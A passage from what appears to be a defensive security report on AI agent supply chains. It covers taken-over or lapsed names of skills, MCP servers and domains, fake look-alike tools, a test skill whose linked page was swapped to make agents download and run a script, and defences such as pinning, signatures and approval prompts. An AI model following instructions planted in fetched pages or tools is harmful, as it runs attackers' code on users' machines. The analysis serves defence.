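The attacker built a following and exploited it in only nine days. An abandoned name comes with a following but limits the attacker to whatever tools are available, whereas a clone can imitate any product that is popular that week. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* adds that Zenity Labs found hundreds of reserved but empty package names, apparently held for future attacks. The article does not mention whether any of them had previous owners.

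The fake MCP servers also used the names of existing products. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes servers that posed as tools for cryptocurrency exchanges and installed malware on Windows computers. According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026), the security company Apiiro found two of these servers and linked them to an operation with 36 live repositories. The attackers' wallets had received about $49,900 since February, though some of that may have come through the other repositories.

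The malware ran as soon as the host started the server, before the agent called any tool, so asking the user to approve each tool call could not stop it from running.

Malicious skills were common well before July. Koi, another security company, had found 824 on ClawHub by mid-February, when the registry listed about 10,700 skills. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes an attacker who published a skill there that posed as ClawHub's official tool. The skill disappeared from the registry on 3 February, but Snyk found a variant under an almost identical name with nearly 100 installations, so the attacker could carry on without getting the old name back.

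Attackers used three extension names that imitated established publishers on Open VSX, a registry of extensions for code editors, and the registry added the names to its list of malicious extensions. *Open VSX Unblocks Extension IDs Used in Malware Campaign* (Gooding, 2026) reports that Open VSX removed the names from the list in August as the real publishers moved to claim them. As in a takeover, the owner changes while the name stays the same, but this change should make users safer.

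### Trusted names without a trusted owner

Documentation often uses a made-up web address as a placeholder for one the reader should fill in. The domain example.com is reserved for this purpose, but many other placeholders are ordinary domains that somebody can own. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* that the company Manifold Security found such domains in 359,000 GitHub files and 349 agent skills. The domains sent some visitors to scams and hid this from others. The Hacker News' *Placeholder third-party[.]com Referenced Across 1,700+ Repositories Now Serves Malicious Content* (2026) describes a similar case in which Windows users saw a page that tried to trick them into running a command.

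The references remain in the skills, and an agent that opens one of these addresses could load a hostile page. But the skills' authors never owned the domains, so they could not have abandoned them. Someone else may have owned a domain and let it lapse, but that person's reputation is not why the address appears in a skill.

The redirects may not have been aimed at agents. Krebs on Security (2025) described a study of "parked" domains, which are mostly expired or dormant names and misspellings of popular websites. The vast majority redirected visitors to sites that promoted scams and malware. According to The Hacker News' *Hackers Spend Nearly $7 Million on Expired Domains to Redirect Traffic* (2026), buyers re-registered about 65,000 expired domains a day in the first half of 2026, and criminals used some of them for their inherited traffic and reputation.

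Someone who has never heard of a tool could therefore buy its author's lapsed domain. If the domain had been the address of an online MCP server, the host would probably fail to connect, because an ordinary scam page can't respond as an MCP server. A skill that has the agent read a page at that address is more vulnerable, because the agent will read whatever page is there.

Scope squatting is harder to classify. A scope is a namespace at the start of a package's name, often a company's name, and a squatter is an outsider who registers it. *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) reported the practice in June. Squatters usually target organisations that have not yet opened an account on the registry, which is impersonation. It would be a takeover only if the organisation had once held the scope and given it up, and it is unclear whether that had happened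 on ClawHub.

Names invented by AI models have no previous owner either. Aikido, a security company, found that one invented package name had spread through agent skills to 237 repositories. Other people's computers had already tried to download the package, but one of Aikido's researchers registered the name before an attacker did. SC Media's *Attackers exploit AI-hallucinated web domains through ‘phantom squatting’* (2026) describes two cases in which attackers registered the invented domains first, one resembling a national postal service's domain and the other a bank's.

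### A linked page that changed after review

In June AIR published the results of a test with a skill it had built to look like a helper for Google's design tool Stitch. The company submitted the skill to a GitHub collection with about 36,000 stars (The Hacker News, 2026). The maintainers accepted it after a few days, so it appeared to share the collection's popularity. AIR then advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

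The skill directed agents to an installation guide at a web address that looked like Google's but belonged to AIR. At first the address led to Google's real documentation, and every security scanner AIR tried marked the skill as safe. After people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR.

AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents. The Hacker News advises scepticism about this figure because AIR was launching its own skills marketplace and nobody else had confirmed the count. The method is better supported, because Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, reconstructed the test from the submission, the review and the skill file, which were all still public on GitHub.

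AIR owned the address throughout, so the test was a rug pull. But the agents would presumably also have followed the new page if the address had lapsed and a stranger had bought it. The test is therefore good evidence that a skill can pass inspection and still leave its users dependent on whoever controls an outside address.

The test may also have created a future dangling reference. Hoppe found that the skill was still available in September with the links in place, so anyone who installs or copies it relies on AIR to keep paying for the domain.

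### Dead links inside working skills

AIR later searched for live skills that took software or instructions from dead links. According to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Air*, the company found 925, registered the links, and "took control" of roughly 134,000 agents that had installed the skills.

If that account is right, this is the closest anyone has come to testing a complete takeover with real users. The references were still in use, AIR could register the names, and the agents accepted what they found there. However, AIR took over addresses inside the skills, not the names of the skills themselves. Some of the links may have led to names that had never existed, as in the case Aikido described, so some of the 925 skills may not have depended on an abandoned name.

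The number of agents warrants at least as much caution as the earlier figure of 26,000. Sequoia is an investor in AIR, and AIR released a scanner for skills the day it published the results. "Control" could also mean anything from an agent requesting a page to AIR being able to run code on the user's computer. Only the latter would be comparable to the Unit 42 tests on cloud platforms.

Even so, 925 is far more than the 121 skills that Holzbauer and colleagues found behind claimable repositories. They checked the accounts that supplied the skills, while AIR checked addresses in the skills' contents. People who copy a skill also copy all its outside links, so surveys that check only the source repository could miss much of the danger.

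There is also, after all, a count of lapsed domains behind online MCP servers. For The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), the vendor OX Security contributed an analysis of 15,465 listings from five registries. After removing duplicates, OX had 5,095 server addresses, of which 2.3 percent, or about 117, no longer led anywhere. Six were on expired domains that anyone could register:

6 ÷ 5,095 = 0.12 percent

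Only about one in twenty of the dead addresses was claimable. The article doesn't mention a takeover of any of the six, but OX's method, like the earlier response tests, could have missed domains that strangers had already bought.

AIR also studied the web pages that agents find through search. Antipov (2026), in *Домен умер, но поисковик о нём помнит*, reports that AIR tried about 2,000 queries typical of AI assistants, examined about 6,500 websites, and found 36 unregistered domains that still appeared in the results. AIR described how an attacker could use these domains but offered no evidence of widespread abuse.

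Abandoned tools can also put users at risk even if nobody takes over their names. In *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, Zorz (2026) reports that coding agents still install discontinued servers that appeared in their training data. These servers have serious flaws that nobody is fixing, and an attacker who can exploit one doesn't need to own the server's name.

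### What a lack of confirmed cases can show

A successful takeover may look like a routine update, so users are unlikely to report one. Security companies usually start with malicious code and trace it back to the account that published it. In the Paperclip case, Zenity Labs dated the fake organisation's creation to three days before its skills were first installed. After a takeover, by contrast, the account would be newer than the oldest links to it.

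Investigators have to look for that mismatch. For example, a scan of file contents could identify all 824 malicious skills on ClawHub without showing whether any of the publishers' names had previously belonged to someone else, so a takeover might already be recorded as an ordinary malicious skill.

Malicious skills can also go unnoticed for a long time. The Paperclip attacker uploaded two packages to PyPI, the Python registry, and defenders spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour. The malicious skills remained on Skills.sh for 22 days and spent much of that time on its public list of trending skills. A stranger who took over a skill with 25 downloads would attract far less attention.

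Most of the reports come from companies that sell protection. These companies have a strong incentive to publicise the first confirmed takeover, and both AIR and OX have searched specifically for claimable addresses. The lack of such a report is some evidence that takeovers are not widespread. But the same companies also benefit when a possible attack sounds like a common one. Unit 42 analysed mismatches in skills and attributed 81.1 percent to developers' oversights and 18.9 percent to hostile intent, so a vendor's count of suspicious skills may consist mostly of mistakes.

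A simple calculation gives a sense of what the silence can rule out. Suppose strangers have carried out n malicious takeovers, and for each there is an independent chance d that somebody identifies it and publishes the case. The chance of seeing no published case is then:

(1 − d)ⁿ

If each takeover had a 20 percent chance of being publicly reported, five takeovers would all go unreported about a third of the time, and fifty almost never would. If the chance were only 2 percent, all fifty would go unreported 36 percent of the time. Nobody has measured this chance for AI tools. These figures also assume that takeovers are discovered independently, but discovering one could expose others by the same attacker. Reports are scattered across company blogs and news sites, so a confirmed case could exist that few people have heard of.

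The lack of confirmed cases is therefore evidence against a large wave of easily recognised takeovers, but only weak evidence against a handful affecting unpopular tools. Attackers may also have had little reason to take over abandoned names, since most claimable tools in the surveys seem to have had few users and a new look-alike could reach the trending list in nine days. Abandoned names would become more attractive if registries got better at blocking look-alikes, or if more of today's popular tools lost their owners while people were still using them.

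## What registries do with names after deletion, renaming or expiry

A stranger can take over an abandoned name only if the service that issued it will issue it again. For most AI tools that service is GitHub, because index registries mostly link to GitHub repositories and the official MCP Registry builds many of its names from GitHub usernames. GitHub lets other people register old usernames and permanently blocks only some of the repository names under them. The MCP Registry checks who controls a username or domain when someone logs in to publish, but its documentation doesn't mention checking whether the same person published there before.

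| Name | Who can use it next | Waiting period | Name retirement | Ownership check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub username, after the owner deletes the account | Anyone | 90 days | No | Account login |
| GitHub username or organisation name, after a rename | Anyone | None stated | No | Account login |
| GitHub repository name, after either event | The next holder of the account name | Same as for the account name | Only for heavily used repositories and published build add-ons | Account login |
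| GitHub container image name, after either event | The next holder of the account name | Same as for the account name | Only above 5,000 downloads | Account login |
| MCP Registry name based on a GitHub account | Apparently the next holder of the username | None beyond GitHub's | None documented | At each login to publish |
| MCP Registry name based on a domain | Apparently the next owner of the domain | None documented | None documented | At each login to publish |
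| MCP Registry entry that its publisher marks as deleted | Anyone with publishing rights in the namespace | None | No, the publisher can restore it | At each login to publish |

### Usernames and repository names on GitHub

When a user deletes an account, GitHub deletes its repositories and makes the username available to anyone after 90 days, according to GitHub's *Personal account reference*. After a user changes their username, anyone can claim the old one, and GitHub mentions no waiting period. The same rule applies when an organisation, a shared account for a company or project, is renamed, according to *Renaming an organization*.

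These rules protect users less after a renaming than after a deletion, even though a renaming is more dangerous. If the author of Ben's weather server had deleted the account on 4 May, the link would have failed at once, and nobody could have registered old-name before 2 August. Ben would have had three months of errors to prompt him to find another tool. But the author renamed the account, so the redirect hid the change from Ben, and under the written rule a stranger could have taken the name the same day.

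When GitHub retires a name, it retires the combination of username and repository name, such as old-name/weather, but not the username itself. A stranger could register old-name but could not create a repository called weather under it. GitHub does this for any public repository that was cloned (copied) more than 100 times or used more than 100 times in automated builds in the week before the rename, and for any that contains a build add-on listed on GitHub's Marketplace. The same thresholds apply to deleted accounts.

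One week is a short time to judge how many people depend on a tool. If 20 people's hosts each made a fresh clone of a server every weekday, they would make exactly 100 clones, and GitHub would not retire the name. GitHub also counts only clones made in the week before the owner leaves, so it would miss a server that becomes popular after its author renames the account, even if people have been sharing the old link.

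For container images, which are programs packaged with everything they need to run, the threshold is 5,000 downloads, with no stated time limit. Some MCP servers come as container images, so a once-popular server of this kind could keep its protection even if hardly anyone downloaded it in its last week.

An owner might try to protect an old username by registering it again with a second account, as Manchester City Football Club did on Twitter. In a 2021 version of its username policy, GitHub prohibited people from holding unused account names for later and warned that it might remove or rename such accounts without notice. If that rule still applies, an owner who holds an old GitHub name only to stop others from taking it could lose it.

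### Whose rules apply to other catalogues

For an index registry, the rules of the service that hosts the files often matter more than the registry's own. A skill on Skills.sh depends on a GitHub repository, so GitHub's rules may allow a stranger to replace the skill even if Skills.sh never reassigns the listing. Two Claude Code plugins in the same catalogue can face different risks if their files are hosted on different services.

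When researchers examined these services, Hugging Face let strangers register deleted account names and PyPI let them register most deleted package names, while npm blocked the names of packages it had removed as malicious. These practices may have changed since.

### How the MCP Registry establishes ownership

According to the MCP Registry, a GitHub login always lets authors publish under their own username, but only an organisation's owners can publish under its name. Ordinary membership used to be enough, so any member could publish or overwrite servers under the organisation's name.

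Organisation names are probably less likely than personal ones to be abandoned when one person leaves. GitHub requires an organisation's sole owner to transfer or delete the organisation before deleting their own account. But a technical limitation currently prevents the MCP Registry's ordinary login command from publishing for organisations, so authors have to use GitHub's automated builds or an access token. Some may publish under their personal namespace because it is easier, which ties the server to one person's account.

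An author proves control of a web domain by placing a public key in the domain's DNS records or in a file on its website. The author signs the login request with the matching private key. The registry looks up the public key at each login.

The MCP Registry's DNS login check is safer in one respect than the permanent permission Maven Central gives Java authors. When a domain lapses and its new owner replaces the DNS records, the old owner can no longer log in to the MCP Registry but can still publish on Maven Central. On both registries, the new owner can prove control of the domain and start publishing.

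A domain's previous owner can still have access to the registry after selling the domain. If the buyer keeps the existing DNS records, the seller's public key may still be among them, and the registry accepts a login that matches any valid key in those records. The documentation advises publishers to remove old keys, but a buyer may not know what the record is for.

The registry checks for a matching server name inside PyPI packages and container images as well as npm packages. According to MCP Registry's *Package Types*, the name goes in the description of a PyPI package and in a label on a container image. The check makes it harder to list somebody else's package as one's own, but it does not prevent a takeover, because a stranger who holds the old username can put the old server name in a new package. Versions of the registry before 1.7.9 also skipped the check for container images whenever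 the image store was limiting the registry's requests, according to *CVE-2026-45781 Detail* (2026) in NVD, the US government's database of software flaws.

The weakest ownership check applies to ready-made bundles that authors release on GitHub or GitLab. The check requires only that the bundle's web address contain the letters "mcp". Each registry entry must also include a digest of the file, which host applications compare with the download before installing it. If a stranger took over the account and replaced the file, the new file would fail this comparison unless they could also publish a new registry entry with a new digest.

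### Whether a new holder could publish under an old entry

The documentation suggests, but does not state, that a new holder of an old username could publish new versions of the previous holder's servers. Nobody appears to have published a test of this.

The most direct evidence comes from a security advisory about a different flaw in the MCP Registry (GitHub, 2026). The advisory explains that when an author published through GitHub's automated builds, the registry's code read the repository owner's name and granted permission to publish any server under "io.github." followed by that name. The advisory does not mention any check of the permanent number that GitHub gives each account, which would have distinguished a new holder of the name from the previous one.

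If the stranger who registered old-name logged in to the registry, then under these rules the registry would give the stranger the whole io.github.old-name namespace, including the entry for the weather server. The stranger could not change the versions the author published, because the registry keeps those fixed, but could add a new version that pointed to different code. Any catalogue or host that offers the latest version would then offer the stranger's version.

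GitHub's retirement of popular repository names would not prevent this. If the weather server had been popular enough, GitHub would have retired old-name/weather but left the username old-name available. The registry grants permission by username, so the stranger could publish under the server's old registry name and keep the code somewhere else. Even the most popular servers therefore appear to remain open to takeover in the registry, although GitHub protects their repository names.

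A registry can use GitHub logins without giving the new holder of a username access to the previous owner's packages, as Cargo does.

Model Context Protocol presents namespaces as a guarantee that each server comes from the "legitimate owner" of its name. That guarantee can hold even after a takeover, because GitHub then treats the new holder of the username as its legitimate owner. The registry's operators may have an undocumented safeguard against this. Two researchers could test for one by passing a username between their own accounts and publishing a harmless server from each.

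### Servers at an address outside their namespace

Until November 2025 the registry required an online server's address to match its namespace, so a server named com.example/weather had to run at an address on example.com. joelverhagen (2025) proposed dropping this requirement in *Remove namespace match validation for websiteUrl and remote URL*, and the registry's maintainers accepted the change three days later. The change also made encrypted connections compulsory.

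The old rule would have been awkward for the many authors who use an address on a shared hosting platform. Without the rule, a server can depend on two names that lapse separately:

| What lapses | People who already use the server | People who find it in the registry later |
|---|---|---|
| The domain in the server's registry name | Still reach the author | May get a new version from the domain's next owner |
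| The domain in the server's address | Reach the domain's next owner | Reach the domain's next owner |
| One domain used for both | Reach the domain's next owner | Reach the domain's next owner, who may also be able to change the entry |

Restoring the rule would give an author fewer names to look after, but it would not stop takeovers of lapsed domains. Whoever acquired the domain would gain both the server's traffic and, apparently, control of its entry.

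The Model Context Protocol recommends that authors who run a server on their own domain also use that domain in the server's name, so users can see that the two belong together. This helps users recognise an impostor who lists a server on an unrelated domain. It does not help if the domain lapses and a stranger takes over both the name and the address, because the two still match.

Several publishers can also list the same address, and listing it first does not reserve it. If the domain behind a shared address lapses and someone else registers it, every listing leads to the new owner. Each publisher then has to correct their own entry, and some may have already given up their accounts.

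### Entries marked as deleted

According to the MCP Registry's FAQ, an author cannot currently delete a server. However, MCP Registry's *Publisher-managed "deleted" support* (2026), a February code change, lets authors mark one version or a whole server as deleted. Both can be true if the FAQ means permanent erasure. The registry hides an entry marked as deleted from its ordinary listings but keeps the record, which anyone can still read by requesting deleted entries.

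Keeping the record preserves evidence of who used a name and where it led, but it does not retire the name. Anyone who can publish in a namespace can also change the status of its entries, including from deleted back to active. If a new holder of a username receives the old holder's publishing rights, as the documentation suggests, that person could restore a server that its author had withdrawn. The description of the change lists no exception for entries that the registry's moderators removed.

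The new holder could also mark a working server as deprecated, meaning that people should stop using it, and add a message of up to 500 characters. Authors use such messages to recommend a replacement, so the new holder could use one to recommend a hostile server.

During the design of this feature, a maintainer advised against a separate field for naming a server's replacement, partly because it is hard to transfer trust from one name to another. Leaving out the field keeps software from automatically moving users to a new server. But an author who changes username has no standard way to tell a host application where the server has gone, and must rely on users reading the message.

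Some of the 778 reappearances that Bharti counted may have been deliberate and harmless, because an author who hides an entry and later restores it would produce the same pattern.

Moderators use the same status for servers they remove. According to the MCP Registry's *Moderation policy*, they remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that do not work, and erase a server's details only in extreme cases. An abandoned server that no longer runs would qualify, and removing it would get rid of a dangling reference. But under the policy, users should expect little or no moderation, which fits Wang and colleagues' finding that most servers that stopped giving usable replies stayed listed. The policy does not list a change of owner as grounds for removal.

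These changes reach most users only if other catalogues copy them. The MCP Registry recommends that catalogues keep each server's status up to date, and its interface includes deleted entries when a catalogue requests recent changes. According to its guidance, "deleted" typically means a breach of the moderation policy. But authors can now set that status themselves, so the status alone doesn't show whether moderators found malware or the author lost interest.

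### A proposal to repeat the ownership check

In September 2025 a GitHub user proposed that the registry check domains regularly. In *Trust at first contact for MCP*, nembal objected that an author proves control of a domain only once, so neither the registry nor users can tell if someone else later takes over the server's address.

Under the proposal, the domain's owner would publish a DNS record containing the server's address and a public key. The registry would send the server a random challenge, and the server would sign it with the matching private key. The registry would repeat the check on a schedule, by default no more than once a day, and put a warning on the entry if a server that had passed later failed.

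A lapsed domain would fail this test while it had no owner, and would keep failing if the new owner did not publish a suitable record. The current system misses both cases. The warning could reach users before a stranger set up a replacement server.

A better-prepared stranger could still pass the repeated check, because the new owner of a domain controls its DNS records and can publish a new key. The proposal accepts a new key if the server can sign with it, since honest owners sometimes need to replace their keys. The check would therefore show that the server and the domain currently belong together, but not that they belong to the same person as before. To find that out, the registry would also have to ask for a signature from the old key or look for a lapse in the domain's registration history.

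Regular checks also produce false alarms, because a single hosting failure can make dozens of servers unreachable at once, as happened in Wang and colleagues' tests. The proposal allows a grace period before a warning, which would prevent some of these alarms but give a new owner more time before anyone noticed.

### The case against permanent retirement

Most of the takeovers in this report would be impossible if GitHub never let anyone reuse a username and every registry did the same for its names. Mariconti and colleagues and Gruss and colleagues both favoured a ban on reuse. But a ban also affects people who have done nothing wrong, many of them the original owners.

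GitHub's limited version already causes this problem for users who held the names before. XuHandsome, in *After the acount username changed, The repository [name] has been retired*, described renaming one of their two accounts and giving its old username to the other. GitHub then refused to let the second account create a repository under its old name. In another forum discussion, *Changing username case*, a user could not return to an earlier username because GitHub had reserved the names of the old repositories.

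Even a short waiting period can keep a previous owner from reclaiming a name. Rodrigo, a user of the hosting company Vercel, gave up a username while rearranging two accounts and could not reclaim it for the account that had held it. A reply on the company's forum suggested that Vercel held old usernames for four days for personal accounts and seven for teams. The delay was inconvenient, but Rodrigo would have lost the name for good if Vercel had retired it permanently.

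The PyPI figures from Gu and colleagues suggest how common returning owners are. People reused 24,904 deleted package names, and in 8,283 cases the new maintainer was a different person. That leaves

24,904 − 8,283 = 16,621

cases, or two-thirds, in which the same maintainer presumably came back. A complete ban would therefore have blocked twice as many returning owners as newcomers. If PyPI had let the original owners reclaim their names, it could have avoided most of the inconvenience while still keeping the names from strangers. An exemption of this kind requires the registry to remember who the original owner was, and to recognise that person after they have deleted their account.

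Legitimate successors are hard for registries to accommodate. A company may buy a tool, or volunteers may continue a project after its author has left, and taking over the old name lets existing users receive fixes without changing their settings. The software cannot distinguish this from a hostile takeover, because in both cases a new person supplies code under a trusted name. A registry that wants to allow one and block the other needs evidence that the old owner agreed to the transfer, which may be impossible to get if the owner has disappeared.

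Trademark holders can have a claim to a name even if they never held the account. GitHub accepts trademark complaints about usernames, but its support staff will not otherwise release an unavailable name. If a registry retired names permanently and without exceptions, a company could be unable to use its own brand because a stranger once registered it and then left. Exceptions can also be good for security. A permanent block on the names that Open VSX unblocked in August 2026 would have kept the real publishers from using them.

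A complete ban on reuse would also let someone register hundreds of desirable names and delete them so that nobody else could ever use them. GitHub's 2021 rule against holding unused names was presumably meant to keep good names available, which such a ban would make harder.

Each exception means work for the registry's staff. *Child Thread*, part of the Rust developers' discussion of registry names, describes how NuGet, the package registry for Microsoft's .NET software, lets publishers reserve the beginning of a package name. Publishers apply by email, and NuGet's maintainers settle disputes. The discussion notes that this system handles renames and transfers poorly, and that the Rust registry's team would have to verify claims if it adopted a similar one. A registry can easily store a list of old names, but its staff need time to decide who deserves to get one back. The MCP Registry already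 describes its capacity for moderation as limited.

These objections are much weaker against narrower rules than against retiring every username everywhere. A registry of AI tools can refuse to pass an old namespace to a new account even if GitHub gives that account the old username. The new holder of old-name could still use GitHub normally and would need a different name only when publishing to the MCP Registry. The rule would affect few people, because it would apply only to usernames under which somebody had already published a server.

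## Checks that tie trust to content or owner instead of a name

A registry that retires old names removes one of the four conditions for a takeover, but users can't make a registry do this. Users and host applications can remove two of the others, either by dropping the lasting reference to an outside name or by making the software check something besides the name before it loads a tool. Both approaches work well for code on the user's own computer, but much less well for online servers, because the host never receives the code it would need to check.

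The table applies each defence to the invented weather server. Ben runs the server on his laptop and fetches its code from the author's old GitHub address, which a stranger took over on 23 July. Dev connects to the author's online copy. For this comparison, we assume that the author also let the domain lapse, and that the stranger bought it and now runs a server at the same address.

| Defence | Condition it removes | Ben's local server | Dev's online server |
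|---|---|---|---|
| Pinning to a digest | Software checks only the name | The stranger's code doesn't load | No protection |
| Private copy | A reference persists | Ben keeps the code he read in February | Works only if Dev can get the code and run it himself |
| Signature checked against a saved key | Software checks only the name | The stranger's release fails the check | Works only if the server must prove that it holds the key |
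| Warning when the address changes | Software checks only the name | No warning, because the address is the same | No warning, because the address is the same |
| New approval when a tool's definition changes | Software checks only the name | Too late, because the stranger's code is already running | Works only if the stranger changes the definition |
| New approval when the owner changes | Software checks only the name | Works if the host compares permanent account or repository numbers | Works if the host can tell that the domain has a new owner |
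| Scan of the user's own settings | A reference persists | Finds the abandoned name from 4 May until 20 July | Finds the lapsed domain until the stranger buys it |

Nobody appears to have tested any of these defences against the takeover of a real abandoned tool name. Researchers have run experiments on new approvals and on a method that compares a tool's answers with earlier ones. The case for the other defences rests on reasoning about how they work, which is strong for digests but weaker for any defence that relies on a user to read a warning.

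### Pinning to a digest

To pin a tool, a user chooses a version, ideally after reviewing it, and saves its digest in the settings. Whenever the software downloads the tool, it computes the digest of the new files and loads the tool only if that digest matches the saved one. Git, the system that stores code on GitHub, gives each saved state of a project (a commit) an identifier computed from its contents. Requesting a commit by its identifier therefore has the same effect, and Saraf and Balassiano recommend it for AI models from Hugging Face.

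If Ben had pinned the server to the commit he read in February, his host would have requested that commit from the stranger's repository. If the stranger had not copied it, the server would have failed to start, leaving Ben an outage to investigate. If the stranger had copied it, Ben would have received the original author's code.

A version number offers less protection because someone who takes over a repository can attach an old version number to new code. This doesn't work on a package store that never lets anyone reuse a version number.

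Many users don't fix a version number. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) examined public GitHub repositories that contained settings for coding agents. Of 1,063 agent setups with MCP settings, 260 (24.5 percent) named at least one package without a version. The rest did not necessarily pin their packages, because some may have used only online servers. npm also may not download an unpinned package again at every start, because it can reuse a copy already on the computer.

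A pinned package can also load other packages that the user has not pinned. This probably explains why three tools in the study by Chen and colleagues changed after being reinstalled at the same versions. The servers used a shared library that accepted a wide range of versions of another package, and the reinstallation apparently picked a different one. Only the wording of error messages changed, but a hostile package could have been installed in the same way. Kapner and colleagues point out that to prevent this, a user needs a lockfile, which lists the exact version of every package involved.

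Even with every package fixed, a local server may rely on an online service. In the same experiment, one documentation tool's answers moved further and further from the originals over 55 days. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the service the tool queries. Dev's problem is more basic, because his computer receives only the server's answers and has no files to compare with a digest.

The main drawback of pinning is that it also blocks security fixes. If the author repairs a flaw in the weather server, Ben keeps the flawed version until he changes the pin. Changing the pin brings back some of the original risk, because Ben has to look up the new version by name. If he had visited the old address in August and saved the digest of the latest version, he would have pinned the stranger's code. Pinning therefore protects a user between updates, and each update needs a new check of who published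 it.

### Keeping a private copy

A company can copy a tool into its own storage and have all its hosts load it from there. The original name then matters only when somebody updates the copy. Saraf and Balassiano recommend private copies of AI models for sensitive systems, as long as the company scans each model before copying it.

Existing software makes it fairly easy to keep copies of packages. *X.js* (2026), a collection of tests for security flaws in npm packages, used its own npm registry, which saved a copy of each package the first time a test needed it. The copies were meant to keep the tests working, not to prevent takeovers. For 37 of the published flaws, the affected version had disappeared from npm before it could be collected.

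A private registry gives less protection if it automatically fetches anything missing or new from the public registry, as the PyPI mirror studied by Gu and colleagues did. Somebody has to approve updates before they enter the private copy.

Copying also leaves the links inside a tool unchanged. A private copy of the weather server would presumably still get its forecasts from an outside service, whose domain could also lapse.

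### Signatures and build records

A signature can let a user accept updates without trusting the name alone. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) describes how this works for MCP servers. The publisher signs each release with a private key that nobody else has. The host saves the matching public key and uses it to check every later release. A stranger who registers the publisher's old username doesn't get the private key, so their releases fail the check. The publisher's own updates pass, which makes signatures more convenient than pins.

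This protection works only if the host keeps using the public key it saved while the author still controlled their account or domain. If the host downloads the key from that account or domain at every update, a stranger who has taken it over can supply a different key.

A provenance record links a release to the repository and build process that produced it. It can show that nobody altered the package after the build. But if the record identifies the repository only by name, a stranger who has taken over the name can produce a record that looks valid. Including GitHub's permanent repository number would show that it is a different repository.

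A valid signature doesn't show that a release is safe. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* notes that a signature covers everything in the package, including hidden code and compromised dependencies. A signature also doesn't show that the same person is still in charge. Someone who buys a tool together with its key can sign hostile releases that pass every check. Releases from an honest volunteer who continues an abandoned project without the key will fail those checks. Signatures are good at stopping someone who has only the name, as is usual in a takeover of an abandoned account.

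### Remembering a server from its first use

Some software saves a server's identifying details the first time it connects and warns the user if those details later change. Kraishan recommends that hosts do this with the addresses of online servers and the digests of packages, and that a move to a different host address require the user's consent.

Such moves seem rare enough for users to take the warnings seriously. At the rate that Wang and colleagues observed, six in 1,000 a month, someone with ten online servers would see this many warnings a year:

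10 × 12 × 0.006 = 0.72

The check would warn Dev about a harmless change when the author moves the weather server to a new hosting company, but it would miss a stranger buying the lapsed domain, because the address stays the same. It is useful against someone who gains control of a registry entry and points it at a different server.

The certificate that secures an online connection confirms only that the server belongs to whoever controls the domain now, so the new owner of a lapsed domain can get a valid one. A host could instead save the server's key and warn Dev if it changed. But honest operators also replace keys, such as when they move to new equipment, and nobody appears to have measured how often this happens with MCP servers.

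An operator could reduce false alarms by signing each new key with the old one, which a stranger who had bought only the domain could not do. An honest author who had lost the old key could not do it either, so a person would still need to investigate the warning.

Chen and colleagues propose a system, ProbeID, that checks whether a tool still behaves as it did when it was trusted. It sends a set of test requests to the trusted tool and saves the answers. Later it repeats a random selection of the requests and rejects the tool if the answers differ too much. ProbeID needs only the answers, so it works even for an online server.

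In one experiment, ten tools were replaced with altered versions. For eight of them, at least one saved request could reveal the change. The other two always passed because none of the saved requests triggered the altered behaviour. For the eight detectable replacements, a strict comparison using 32 randomly chosen requests wrongly accepted the altered tool in 0.6 percent of trials, and with 64 requests it never did. When an agent used the system, the number of tasks with corrupted data fell from 15 to 9 out of 16.

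These are the best measurements of any defence that could help Dev, but the defence is poorly suited to a weather server because genuine forecasts change from day to day. In the study, three of the seven real tools whose answers changed belonged to a weather server that was working properly.

### Asking the user again

A host could also ask for new approval when something important about a tool changes. It is hard to catch the changes that matter without asking so often that users stop reading the requests. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) studies this trade-off for changes in the inputs a tool accepts.

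One example is a real tool that runs commands on the user's computer. In one version, the agent could supply a command and a time limit. In the next, it could also choose which program would interpret the command. All the old calls still worked, so a developer would consider the update compatible, but the agent could now do things the user had not approved.

SchemaCaps saves the list of permitted inputs when the user approves a tool. When the server sends a new list, SchemaCaps checks whether it allows anything the old one did not. If so, it suspends the tool and asks the user. If the new list is the same or narrower, the tool keeps its approval.

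Ameur and colleagues applied this rule and three simpler ones to 604 releases of 39 MCP servers, published between January 2025 and September 2026:

| When the host asks for new approval | Number of requests |
|---|---|
| After any change to a tool's definition, including its description | 2,004 |
| After any change to its inputs | 1,197 |
| When its inputs may allow something new (SchemaCaps) | 645 |
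| When old calls may stop working | 617 |

SchemaCaps needed only 28 more requests than the rule about old calls, which missed 412 changes that allowed something new. The strictest rule needed about three times as many requests as SchemaCaps. These are counts of tools, so a host that grouped each update's changes could show fewer messages. The researchers sampled at most 20 releases per server, so the counts for busy servers could be too low.

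SchemaCaps is a poor choice against a takeover because it ignores changes to a tool's description. In the email attack that Li and Gao tested, the stranger only needed to rewrite a description, and SchemaCaps would allow that change without requiring approval. The strictest rule would catch it. None of the rules can detect a tool that keeps its definition but changes its behavior, as Ameur and colleagues confirmed in a staged test.

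Their software also suspends every tool if a server's identity changes, but it identifies a server by the command that starts it and the name it reports. In Ben's case, the command would be the same, and the stranger could copy the name. For a local server, any check of definitions also comes too late, because the stranger's program is already running by then.

Asking for approval when the owner changes would address takeovers directly. In Ben's case, the host could detect a change by comparing GitHub's permanent account and repository numbers at each update. In Dev's case, it would need the domain's registration history. The argument for this check rests on its design, since nobody appears to have published a test of a host that uses it.

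### Whether users would read the warnings

Ameur and colleagues did not test their system on real users, and warn that even 645 requests could lead people to approve without reading. The other evidence is indirect. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied when hosts ask before an agent uses a destructive tool, such as one that deletes files. They estimated the effect of asking about every tool its server had not labelled harmless.

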